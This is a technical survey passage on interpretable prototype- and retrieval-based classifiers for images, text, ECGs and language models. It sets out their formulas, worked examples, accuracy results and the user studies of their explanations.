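A decoder only approximates the reverse of its encoder. ProtoFlow, described in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024), avoids this approximation by using a normalizing flow, a network made entirely of reversible steps. One such step splits a vector into two halves, leaves the first unchanged and adds to the second a value computed from the first. Suppose the halves are 3 and 5, and a neural network turns the 3 into 7. The result is 3 and 12. To reverse the step, the model computes 7 from the 3 again and subtracts it from 12 to recover the 5.

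In ProtoFlow a prototype is a region of latent space, described by a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Each class has K of these, ten in the experiments, and the probability of class y is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{yk}\, \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, \mu_{yk}, \Sigma_{yk})}{\sum_{c}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ck}\, \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, \mu_{ck}, \Sigma_{ck})}$$

where the w are learned weights. Running the network backwards turns any point in a prototype's region into an image. Users can therefore look at many samples from one prototype, which may show whether it stands for a blue jay's colour or its shape.

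The flow maps a given point back to an image exactly. In the other direction, it adds random noise to the vectors, so the same photograph can be mapped to different points, and Carmichael and colleagues average 100 passes for each prediction.

ProtoFlow reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10, where earlier prototype networks reached roughly 85%. It did much worse on harder photographs, with 53.6% on cat and dog breeds. On CUB it reached 50.6%, compared with 76.4% for a ProtoPNet trained for comparison. Resolution may explain some of that difference, because the pretrained flows accepted images of at most 64 by 64 pixels and ProtoPNet's images had about twelve times as many pixels. ProtoFlow also overfitted the smaller datasets.

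A single picture of a prototype can be misleading. Carmichael and colleagues trained one version of their model with an extra loss that favours consistent predictions for altered copies of an image. The centre of each prototype then produced a good-looking picture, but samples from the rest of the prototype's region were mostly noise. Without that loss, the centres produced blurry, uninformative pictures, while the samples were good pictures of the right class.

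The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes such a mismatch less surprising. If a latent space has 3,072 dimensions (one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image) and a prototype has a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly all samples lie about √3072, or 55, from the centre, even though the centre is the most probable single point. However, Carmichael and colleagues found that real images lay closer to the centres in the version with the good samples.

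### Prototypes stored as pictures

Some models avoid decoding by making the prototype an image from the start. In *Deep Transformation-Invariant Clustering*, Monnier, Groueix and Aubry (2020) group unlabelled images by comparing their pixels with those of learned prototype images. A network first predicts how to shift, recolour or bend each prototype to fit the input. The survey *Compositional Scene Representation Learning via Reconstruction* (2022) notes that such prototypes are easy to understand but take up more storage and are hard to optimise. The approach also fails when no manageable set of transformations covers the differences within a class. For example, a bird that turns its head reveals previously hidden feathers, which no simple warp of the prototype can supply.

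*ProtoSemImage* (2026) applies the idea to text. It renders documents as images and learns one or more prototype images for each class. Another network can translate these prototypes back into likely words. The model still falls short in accuracy.

Generated images can also serve as prototypes without training on photographs of the classes. In *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025), a language model writes descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns them into the images used to classify real photographs. The generated images are sharp but, like ProDG's, partly reflect what the generator tends to produce.

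*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* takes a more careful route. Its model, PGCM, divides an image into parts, matches each part to prototypes and reads off named concepts such as "blond hair", from which it predicts the class. During training, it decodes each prototype's vector eⱼ into a picture and then encodes that picture again:

$$e'_j = f_{\mathrm{enc}}\big(f_{\mathrm{image}}(e_j)\big)$$

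The model predicts with e′ⱼ and never uses eⱼ directly, so the classifier cannot use any information that the decoder leaves out of the image.

PGCM's finished prototypes, however, are real image parts rather than generated images. Halfway through training, PGCM replaces each prototype with the most similar image part from the training data and discards the learned vector. The encoder continues to learn and re-encodes the stored image parts, so each prototype's vector still matches its image part. ProtoPNet, by contrast, has to freeze its backbone after the last projection.

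The bird experiments are a weaker test of the idea. The researchers first ran every CUB photograph through a separate trained network and gave PGCM only the resulting vectors, so the decoder rebuilds vectors rather than pictures. Each prototype stands for a whole photograph. PGCM identified 63.4% of the birds, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary network in the same setup. On celebrity portraits, where PGCM worked with image parts, it scored 83.0% and the ordinary network scored 84.7%.

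### What each kind of picture guarantees

The classifier and the decoder in Li and colleagues' network receive the same vector, but the decoder may not reproduce everything the classifier uses. Its squared error averaged 4.22 per digit, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Leaving out a white mark of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background would add only 4 to that error. If the mark were a confound, the classifier could depend on it while the decoded prototype showed a convincing digit without the mark.

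PGCM's extra encoding step suggests that any decoded prototype could be tested by encoding the picture again and measuring the result's distance from the original vector. A large distance means that the picture has lost some information, but a small one means only that the encoder can recover the information, possibly from a faint texture that no person would notice.

An invertible map cannot lose the mark, but invertibility doesn't determine which details count in a match. For example, a map could take an image made of just two numbers, multiply the first by 100 and divide the second by 100. This map is reversible, and the recovered image shows both numbers equally clearly, yet distances in the new space depend almost entirely on the first. Matches can also disagree with human judgement. In one of Carmichael and colleagues' tests, images of pure random noise fitted ProtoFlow's prototypes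 well, and the fit quickly worsened as real pixels replaced the noise in random order.

A projected patch has no blur or invented detail, but it is ambiguous because many different patches can have nearly the same vector. Samples from ProtoFlow and the multiple patches in ProtoConcepts can show which details vary within a prototype, but not which details affect the score.

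## Classifying by retrieved training examples

A classifier can also compare a new image with the training images instead of learned prototypes. The simplest version, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), stores a feature vector and a label for every training image. It finds the k stored vectors closest to the new image's vector and predicts the most common label among them. This is close to the exemplar theory that Medin and Schaffer defended. The cases are real photographs, so they need neither a decoder nor projection. But most of these classifiers compare whole images, so a retrieved photograph shows which case was similar but not which part of it mattered.

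### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, start from an ordinary trained network and leave its weights alone. Their method, DkNN, records every layer's output for every training image. For a new image, it finds the k nearest training images at each layer and collects their labels. It then computes the nonconformity of each candidate label j, which is the number of neighbours that disagree with it:

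$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

Here l is the number of layers and Ω with the subscript λ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ. A count of 6 means little without knowing what is normal, so DkNN also computes the count for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled images kept out of training. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images whose true label had at least as much disagreement:

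$$p_j(x) = \frac{\big|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}\big|}{|A|}$$

A is the list of calibration counts. DkNN predicts the label with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility. It also reports a confidence of 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5 and the only classes are sparrow and finch. Ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 13.

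| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Nonconformity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image: sparrow | 3 neighbours | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| First image: finch | 2 neighbours | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Second image: sparrow | 4 neighbours | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Second image: finch | 1 neighbour | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.3 |

The first image is classified as a sparrow with a credibility of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, and the second as a finch with a credibility of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.8. The second image's lower credibility comes from the earlier layers. A classifier that used only the last layer would not detect the problem, because all five of the image's neighbours there are finches.

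A credibility of 0.3 means that 30% of the calibration images had equally weak or weaker support for their true label, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right. Support at this level is not unusual, and only very low values suggest that the training data provides little basis for classifying an image.

With 75 neighbours per layer, DkNN was about as accurate as the network it was built on. It reached 99.1% on MNIST digits, compared with 99.2% for the network, and 90.9% on house numbers, compared with 90.6%. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, which should get low credibility, DkNN's average credibility was 6%, while the network's softmax probability for the predicted digit averaged 33%. They also searched for test images that DkNN confidently labelled differently from the dataset, and found several that were mislabelled in the dataset.

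### Robustness to altered images

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that DkNN would also resist adversarial changes, small alterations chosen to cause a mistake. One type of attack cut the network's accuracy on digits to 0.7%, while DkNN still classified 94.4% of the same altered images correctly. But that attack targeted the network and took no account of the neighbours.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack that directly targets the neighbours DkNN retrieves. Changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reduced DkNN's accuracy on digits from 98.83% to 17.44%. Under the same limit, Papernot and McDaniel's attack on DkNN reduced accuracy to 88.91%.

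Rejecting predictions with a credibility below 0.1 would catch most of the successful attack images, but 28% would still pass, or 43% if pixels could change by 0.3. Accuracy on unaltered digits would fall to 91.15%. Some loss is inherent because credibility is a p-value, so a cut-off of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of ordinary images. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) reports that DkNN is also fragile on CIFAR-10, increasingly so in deeper layers, and adds training on altered images to make it more robust. Checking a prediction against real cases offers limited protection if an attacker can move the image's features close to those of the wrong cases.

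### A large memory on pretrained features

Later systems mostly search a single layer of a large pretrained backbone. In *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*, Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022) stored features for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Their backbone was CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the internet. With the largest CLIP model, a vote among the nearest neighbours reached 79.8% accuracy without further training.

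Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, did the same with DINOv2 and examined how to weight the neighbours' votes. With equal votes, accuracy eventually fell as they added more neighbours, because distant ones counted too much. They therefore gave each neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + r), where r is its rank, starting from 0 for the nearest. The two nearest neighbours, with weights of 0.50 and 0.33, can together outvote the next three, with 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17. With these weights, accuracy rose with the number of neighbours and then levelled off, reaching 83.6% on ImageNet.

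### A few centres for each class

Deep nearest centroids is a compromise between storing every case and learning free prototypes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, divide each class's training images into four clusters and represent each cluster by its average feature vector. An image gets the class of the nearest average. Training adjusts the backbone using

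$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\min_k d(x, p_k^y))}{\sum_c \exp(-\min_k d(x, p_k^c))}$$

where d is the distance in latent space and the p terms on the right are the cluster averages. Unlike ProtoPNet, the model has no final layer of weights, so the distances alone determine the result. ImageNet's thousand classes need only 4,000 stored vectors.

An average of many photographs is not a real photograph, so in one version Wang and colleagues replaced each average with the closest training image for the last ten of 100 passes through the data. The backbone kept learning, and they recomputed the vectors of the chosen images as it changed. This lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 76.37%, still slightly above the 76.20% of an ordinary ResNet-50. One nearby image does not fully explain a prediction, because the prediction also requires that no image of another class be closer. Showing the nearest image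 from another class as well would let readers check this.

In *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*, Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues introduce ProtoKNN, which combines part-prototypes with a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier. They point out that ProtoPNet's training is designed for a linear final layer, which causes difficulty when unknown classes can appear. A linear layer needs new weights for each new class, while a kNN classifier needs only labelled examples. They adapted the training to kNN and report results competitive with a leading method on several datasets.

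### Matching patches before the vote

Whole-image features can retrieve a case for the wrong reason. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, show an ibex against a cloudy blue sky that kNN labels as a parachute, because the nearest training images have similar skies. Their classifiers add a second comparison, between patches:

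1. Find the 50 training images closest to the new image by whole-image features.
2. Divide each image into 49 patches and match those of the new image with those of each candidate.
3. Re-rank the 50 candidates using only the five best pairs of patches.
4. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The two versions match images differently. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the patches of one image as piles of earth and finds the way to rearrange them into the other's that takes the least work. CHM-Corr uses a separate network trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, then keeps the five most similar pairs among the patches it identifies as important. CHM-Corr labels the ibex correctly, mostly by matching parts of the animal.

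The sky can still influence the result, because the first step uses whole-image features and the second only reorders the images the first retrieves. If all 50 had been parachutes, patch matching could not have recovered the ibex. The automatically chosen patches can also include background, which may help accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced them on CUB with five marked body parts, such as the beak and tail, CHM-Corr's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%.

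### Accuracy beside a standard classifier

In the table below, the standard classifier uses the same backbone features as the retrieval method, except that deep nearest centroids trains its own backbone with the same architecture and settings. (CHM-Corr also has the help of its matching network.)

| Method | Backbone | Test images | Accuracy | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep nearest centroids, real images | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.2% |
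| kNN | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| EMD-Corr | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| CHM-Corr | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| kNN | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | CUB | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| EMD-Corr | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | CUB | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| CHM-Corr | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | CUB | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| kNN, weighted by rank | DINOv2, large size | ImageNet | 83.6% | 86.3% |

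On birds, kNN and EMD-Corr trail the standard classifier by less than a point, but CHM-Corr trails by about 2.5 points. On ImageNet, these three methods trail by 1.2 to 1.7 points with ResNet-50, and kNN trails by 2.7 with DINOv2. The gap may be larger with DINOv2 because that backbone learned without labels. A linear classifier can learn which of its features separate the classes, while plain kNN uses the distances unchanged. DisParQ, the 2026 model with a dictionary of parts, came within 0.2 points of a linear classifier on a smaller DINOv2, so retrieving whole photographs is no longer the most accurate way to make explainable predictions from these features.

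Nguyen and colleagues found that retrieval helped on unusual images. With ResNet-50, kNN equalled or beat the standard classifier on all four of their altered or stylised versions of ImageNet, and re-ranking by patches improved the results further. The advantage was less consistent with DINOv2, where Geirhos and colleagues' kNN beat the linear classifier on sketches (61.5% to 59.3%) but trailed it on a set of art and other renditions (62.8% to 74.4%).

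### Neighbours that decide and neighbours on display

Many systems show similar training images beside a prediction, but not all of them use those images to make it. A kNN classifier does, because it predicts by a vote among the labels of the nearest training examples. In other systems, an ordinary network makes the prediction and separate software then looks up similar images, so deleting all of those images would leave the prediction unchanged. Only images used to make the prediction are a case-based explanation in the strict sense, and images looked up afterwards are a post-hoc explanation, however convincing they look.

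Papernot and McDaniel's own work includes an example of the second kind. An ImageNet classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They used the network's last hidden layer to find the ten nearest training images within the predicted class. These showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air, which suggested that the ball had affected the prediction. But the search covered only the class the network had already chosen, so it would have returned basketball images whatever had caused the prediction. Cropping out the ball changed the prediction to "racket", which is better evidence that the ball had an effect.

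*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease) uses a trained language model's features to retrieve similar training examples, from which a kNN classifier makes the prediction. On two text datasets, the classifier's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's. The retrieved examples faithfully explain the kNN classifier's predictions but not the original model's, which sometimes differ.

In some methods, the retrieved neighbours affect the decision but don't determine it alone. *PCNN* retrieves neighbours from the classes that a frozen classifier ranks as most likely. A second network compares the input with these neighbours, and the results re-weight the classifier's scores. Geirhos and colleagues gave 50 neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, which then classified ImageNet pictures with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 69.6% without the neighbours. However, there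 is no vote to show how much each neighbour contributed.

Even a real vote can be hard to display. Nguyen and colleagues' kNN counts 20 neighbours but shows at most five, all from the predicted class. If that class won with eight votes, the reader would see none of the twelve neighbours from other classes, though the display also gives the share of votes. Su and colleagues describe a trade-off in which showing every voter is faithful but may overwhelm the reader, showing a few is simpler but less faithful, and letting fewer cases vote may reduce accuracy.

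A single neighbour also rarely decides the outcome, because the next in line can take its place. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change a kNN prediction. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the median set contained 211 examples. People who want to contest a decision can therefore see which cases produced it, but objecting to one of them will usually change nothing. (Whether retrieved cases help people judge a prediction is a separate question, which needs experiments with users.)

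### Changing the stored cases

A kNN classifier only needs labelled photographs to add a new bird species, whereas ProtoPNet would have to learn new prototypes and final-layer weights, and probably adjust its backbone. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes to their ImageNet memory and identified about 87% of the new images correctly, while accuracy on the original classes changed by at most 0.04 points. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) collects its memory from the web by searching for class names. Its model can handle unfamiliar classes by replacing the memory, although it combines the retrieved features through attention rather than a simple vote.

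This flexibility requires storage space. Nakata and colleagues needed up to 5.3 gigabytes for their ImageNet features and 152 gigabytes for the photographs they kept to show users. 2,000 ProtoPNet prototypes of 128 numbers each fit in about one megabyte. Searching was faster than critics of kNN had feared. Comparing an image with all 1.28 million cases took about 0.1 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor and added 3.6% to the total time. Patch matching is much slower, which is one reason Nguyen and colleagues apply it to only 50 candidates.

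Mislabelled cases do direct harm because they vote on the classification, but they are easy to find and remove. In one of Nakata and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a partridge as a ruffed grouse because five of its ten nearest neighbours had the wrong label. After they deleted the mislabelled images, all ten neighbours were partridges. Cleaning the whole memory removed about 132,500 images and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the backbone. Geirhos and colleagues instead counted how often each stored image had contributed to a wrong decision about another training image. Giving the least reliable images less weight raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%, more than deleting them did. But an unreliable image may be a correctly labelled, unusual case, and reducing its weight could make the classifier worse on similar images.

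Retrieving stored examples can make it easier to remove a patient's data from a classifier, but it also exposes that data in explanations. A hospital could use a backbone trained on public images and keep its patients' scans in a local memory, where deleting a scan ends its influence on later decisions. If the backbone was also trained on that scan, some of the scan's influence would remain in the weights after deletion. The classifier explains its decision about one patient by showing scans from others, so whoever reads the explanation sees those scans too. If the scans must stay private, the classifier can still use them to decide, but it cannot show them as an explanation.

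## Prototypes for text, time series and language models

An image network compares its prototypes with the cells of a grid. Text and signals have no such grid, so researchers must choose which units to compare with the prototypes. They have used whole sequences, sentences, spans of words and short stretches of a signal. A longer unit keeps more context but makes it harder to see which part of it matched.

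### Whole sequences

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced ProSeNet, which compares whole sequences, such as restaurant reviews, with prototypes. Its encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a review one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which ends as a single vector for the review. ProSeNet computes the similarity between this vector and each prototype as e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them, so an exact match scores 1. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, with no negative weights. Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training sequence.

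The input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" has a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service" and 0.30 to the prototype "service is really slow". These prototypes have weights of 2.1 and 1.1 for the negative class, so together they add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78 points to that class's score. The second prototype nearly repeats half of the input but scores low, probably because the comparison covers the whole review, including the praise for the pizza.

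ProSeNet can also shorten its prototypes. It removes one word at a time and keeps the versions whose vectors lie closest to the prototype. On Yelp restaurant reviews, this cut the average length from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy. The remaining words need not be adjacent. For example, shortening one prototype removed a remark about high prices but kept "excellent food" and "was amazing". ProSeNet recomputes the vector from the shortened text, so the comparison uses only the words displayed.

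Ming and colleagues asked online workers which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a given review, with "none" as a fourth option. Excluding questions where "none" was the most common answer, the network's closest prototype matched the workers' most common choice 61.8% of the time, while individual workers matched it 66.7% of the time. After the researchers replaced 13 prototypes and deleted five, the network's rate rose to 68.2%. The other two prototypes were chosen at random and the question was only about sentiment, so workers could choose the network's closest prototype even if its subject differed from the review's.

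### Sentences in order

All the reviews in that experiment had at most 25 words. A single prototype is unlikely to match a longer review that praises the food, complains about the waiter and ends with a verdict. ProtoryNet, introduced in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), therefore converts each sentence into a vector and finds its nearest prototype. An LSTM then processes the sequence of matches and classifies the review.

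ProtoryNet started with 200 prototypes for Yelp reviews. Hong and colleagues pruned these to 15, few enough to read in a minute, without losing accuracy. The table shows how the network handled one review, which it classified as positive. Scores run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Sentence in the review | Nearest prototype | Prototype's score |
|---|---|---|
| "I love having this fairly close to our house" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
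| "This place is fantastic" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| "Impeccable service, great atmosphere and outstanding food" | "The steak was cooked perfectly and the crabcake was a good size" | 0.962 |
| "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" | "If I want to spend that kind of money, I'll go somewhere" with good service | 0.028 |
| "I've been here a couple of times and it never disappoints" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |

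Hong and colleagues obtained the scores by running each prototype through the finished network on its own. For each sentence, the LSTM receives the identity of the nearest prototype and the sentence's similarity to it, but not these scores. The five scores average 0.78, but classifying Yelp reviews by such averages was only 80.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for ProtoryNet. The order of the matches evidently matters, but a reader can't see how the LSTM uses it. As in ProtoPNet, the last stage's only input is prototype matches, but it doesn't combine them in a sum that a reader can check.

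*Learning to Explain* (2025), a paper on explaining large language models, describes a simpler model that compares every sentence with all the prototypes and adds up the sentences' predictions. Each sentence's contribution stays visible, but the order of the sentences doesn't affect the result. The model is a surrogate for a language model that does the classification, so its explanations are post-hoc.

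ProtoryNet's advantage over ProSeNet depended on review length. With an encoder that Hong and colleagues did not train further, ProtoryNet reached 94.9% on longer Yelp reviews, compared with ProSeNet's 93.1%. On reviews of fewer than 25 words, ProtoryNet reached only 86.3%, compared with ProSeNet's 94.3%. In a survey of 111 people, participants agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. They also tried to find the bad match behind three wrong predictions. Participants with technical training did this better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not significant for the others.

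### Topic, tone or syntax

A difficulty particular to text is that topic, tone or syntax can produce a match, and the similarity score does not show which did. In the fourth row of the table, the review says the restaurant is worth its price, and the prototype is a complaint about the price, so they share a topic but have opposite tones. In the third row, the tone is the same, but the subject shifts from service and atmosphere to steak and crabcakes. Form can matter too. Ming and colleagues found a ProSeNet prototype whose nearest reviews were strings of short compliments ending in exclamation marks.

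Hong and colleagues read the drop to 0.028 as a sign that the customer found the restaurant expensive, which its owner might want to know. That is a reasonable reading of the topic, but a reader who took the score as a measure of the sentence's tone would conclude that the customer was unhappy.

Image networks have a similar problem with colour and shape, which Nauta and colleagues studied by changing one property of a photograph at a time. Software can change a bird's hue without changing its outline. This is harder with text, because changing a sentence's tone requires replacing words, which often changes its topic or syntax too.

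### A class defined by absence

ProtoTEx (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is a network that detects propaganda in single sentences from news articles. It encodes a sentence with BART, a pretrained language model, and measures its distance to 20 prototypes. A linear layer turns the distances into class scores. ProtoTEx doesn't project its prototypes onto training examples, so it illustrates each one with the nearest training sentence.

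Propaganda has recognisable features, such as loaded words, but sentences without propaganda share only its absence, so ProtoTEx gives them a single negative prototype. Training alternates between two steps. The first moves the prototypes towards training sentences of their own class, and the second adjusts the encoder and classifier and moves the sentences towards the prototypes. Das and colleagues run both steps separately for each class so that ordinary sentences gather around the negative prototype.

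ProtoTEx and ordinary BART both had an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over the two classes. For the propaganda class, F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are propaganda with the share of propaganda sentences that the network flags. A simpler version of ProtoTEx without the negative prototype scored 0.62, but it also lacked the alternating training, so either change could account for the gain.

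The negative prototype is less useful as an explanation because its nearest training sentences are ordinary, and an input can resemble an ordinary sentence and still contain propaganda.

Matches for the positive class can be ambiguous too. In one input, a scandal sets off a "feeding frenzy", and one of the training sentences retrieved for it mentions an investigation that people see as a "witch hunt". Both phrases are loaded, but both sentences are also about American political scandals. ProtoTEx does not mark which words matter, so Das and colleagues highlighted the loaded phrases by hand.

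### What the propaganda examples did for readers

Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from online workers to a set of 20 sentences. ProtoTEx had misclassified half of the sentences, and the workers knew this error rate. They correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time without help, and 44% of the time when they also saw five random training sentences.

Other workers saw the five training sentences representing the most influential prototypes, either alone or with the model's prediction. Their accuracy was above 44% but below 59%, so in the experiment as run, workers did worse with the explanations than with no help. Das and colleagues then selected subsets of the responses to simulate better and worse models. Workers who saw both explanations and predictions were right in 84% of cases where the model was right and 26% of cases where it was wrong. For a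 simulated model with 75% accuracy, their accuracy was 67%.

People therefore tended to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. No group saw the prediction without the examples, so the study cannot show how much the examples added. The examples may have had some influence of their own, since workers who saw only them were right in 38% of the cases where the model was wrong.

In a second task, workers predicted the model's output from the examples. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues put the rate for random guessing at 40%, so the examples were only weakly helpful for predicting the model's output.

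### Segments of a heartbeat

ProSeNet treated each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as a single sequence. Using 23 prototypes, it sorted the beats into five groups with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a similar recurrent network without prototypes.

Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, use one-second windows across all 12 leads as parts. Earlier projection-based ECG networks learned their prototypes for a fixed list of diagnoses. ProtoSSL learns them first and connects them to diagnoses afterwards:

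1. An encoder and 1,000 prototypes learn from about eight million ECGs without labels. Training rewards the network for giving two ECGs from the same patient similar patterns of prototype scores, and ECGs from different patients different patterns.
2. For a new dataset, software scores how well each prototype fits each diagnosis and assigns 14 prototypes to every diagnosis.
3. Projection replaces each assigned prototype with the nearest window from a training ECG with that diagnosis.
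4. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, learns to predict each diagnosis from the similarity scores.

The score in the second step is

$$q = \frac{\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2)}}$$

Here ā₊ and ā₋ are the prototype's average similarity to ECGs with and without the diagnosis, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.15, the score is 2. The software looks for the assignment with the highest total score, using each prototype at most once.

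However, the assignment must fill every place. PTB-XL, one of the six ECG datasets in the tests, has 71 labels, so the assignment uses 994 of the 1,000 prototypes. Some labels may therefore receive prototypes that barely fit them.

After further training on each of the six datasets, ProtoSSL had an AUROC 0.4 to 2.5 points higher than a prototype network trained from scratch. With its encoder and learned prototypes frozen, it scored higher on two datasets and lower on four. Transfer to sound recordings was less consistent. Even after further training, ProtoSSL recognised emotions in speech slightly less accurately than a network trained from scratch (59.1% versus 60.6%).

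The one-second window suits the shape of a single beat but is too short for many rhythm disorders, such as atrial fibrillation, which show in the timing of several beats.

### How medical students judged the ECG matches

Seven final-year medical students compared the frozen ProtoSSL with the network trained from scratch. They assessed 20 PTB-XL cases, five for each of four diagnoses, without knowing which model was which. Both models had classified every case correctly. The students first judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, then whether its match with the patient's ECG was convincing.

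| Judgement | ProtoSSL | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Every student accepted more of ProtoSSL's prototypes and more of its matches, so both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people. The students agreed less about individual items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

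The network trained from scratch classified PTB-XL better, with an AUROC of 90.0 against 88.1. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate diagnoses, even if those patterns are not typical examples. That would fit the image results, where accurate networks often have matches that people reject. But ProtoSSL was also trained on millions of additional ECGs, and the students saw no network trained on the same ECGs with labels, so the study cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of more data.

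Song and colleagues also point out that acceptable explanations are not necessarily clinically useful. The students never had to decide whether a diagnosis was right, and they saw none of the models' mistakes.

### Writing to and reading from prototype channels

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In a standard transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in every layer. Each channel has a prototype, a learned vector that controls what enters and leaves the channel.

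A token's similarity to the 32 prototypes determines how it divides its information among the channels. This is the write gate. A separate read gate determines how much a later token takes from each channel. In simplified form, the content of channel k at token i and the output for that token are

$$c_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}, \qquad y_i = U \sum_{k} r_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

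Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and U and V are learned matrices. The write share wⱼₖ and the read share rᵢₖ each add up to 1 over the channels. The number βₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old information fades.

If β is 0.5, and the previous token wrote to the channel with a share of 0.2 and the one before it with a share of 0.8, their weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The older token therefore supplies two thirds of the content. Because each channel is a running average, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with attention it grows with the square of the length.

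Yordanov and colleagues trained small models on about 250 million tokens of web text. They compared theirs with a transformer modelled on Meta's LLaMA and with two other designs whose cost grows in proportion to length:

| Model | Perplexity | Language understanding (GLUE) | Writing quality (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
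| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. Another language model judged the writing in pairwise comparisons, which produced the Elo ratings. The Prototype Transformer falls between Mamba and DeltaNet on all three measures.

It also makes poor use of long texts, at least in its smaller version. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the LLaMA-style model's fell from 62.7 to 61.9. Yordanov and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the channels.

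### Learned slots instead of cases

To find out what the prototypes represent, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten passages that activated each one most strongly. The language model GPT-5.1 named the main theme and rated from 1 to 10 how clearly it stood apart from other themes. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.0 for the LLaMA-style model's attention heads and up to 5.9 for features extracted from that model by a sparse autoencoder, a common post-hoc method. But GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, so most prototypes do not represent a single concept.

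Interventions gave more direct evidence. One prototype in a late layer responded to words about women. Blocking it lowered the probability of "women" in test sentences by 3.1% on average and 16.6% at most, with almost no change in overall perplexity. Disrupting a prototype for a male concept raised the probability of "women", while disrupting a neutral one had a negligible effect. The average drop varied by concept and was 10.0% for "New Zealand" but 0.7% for "mental".

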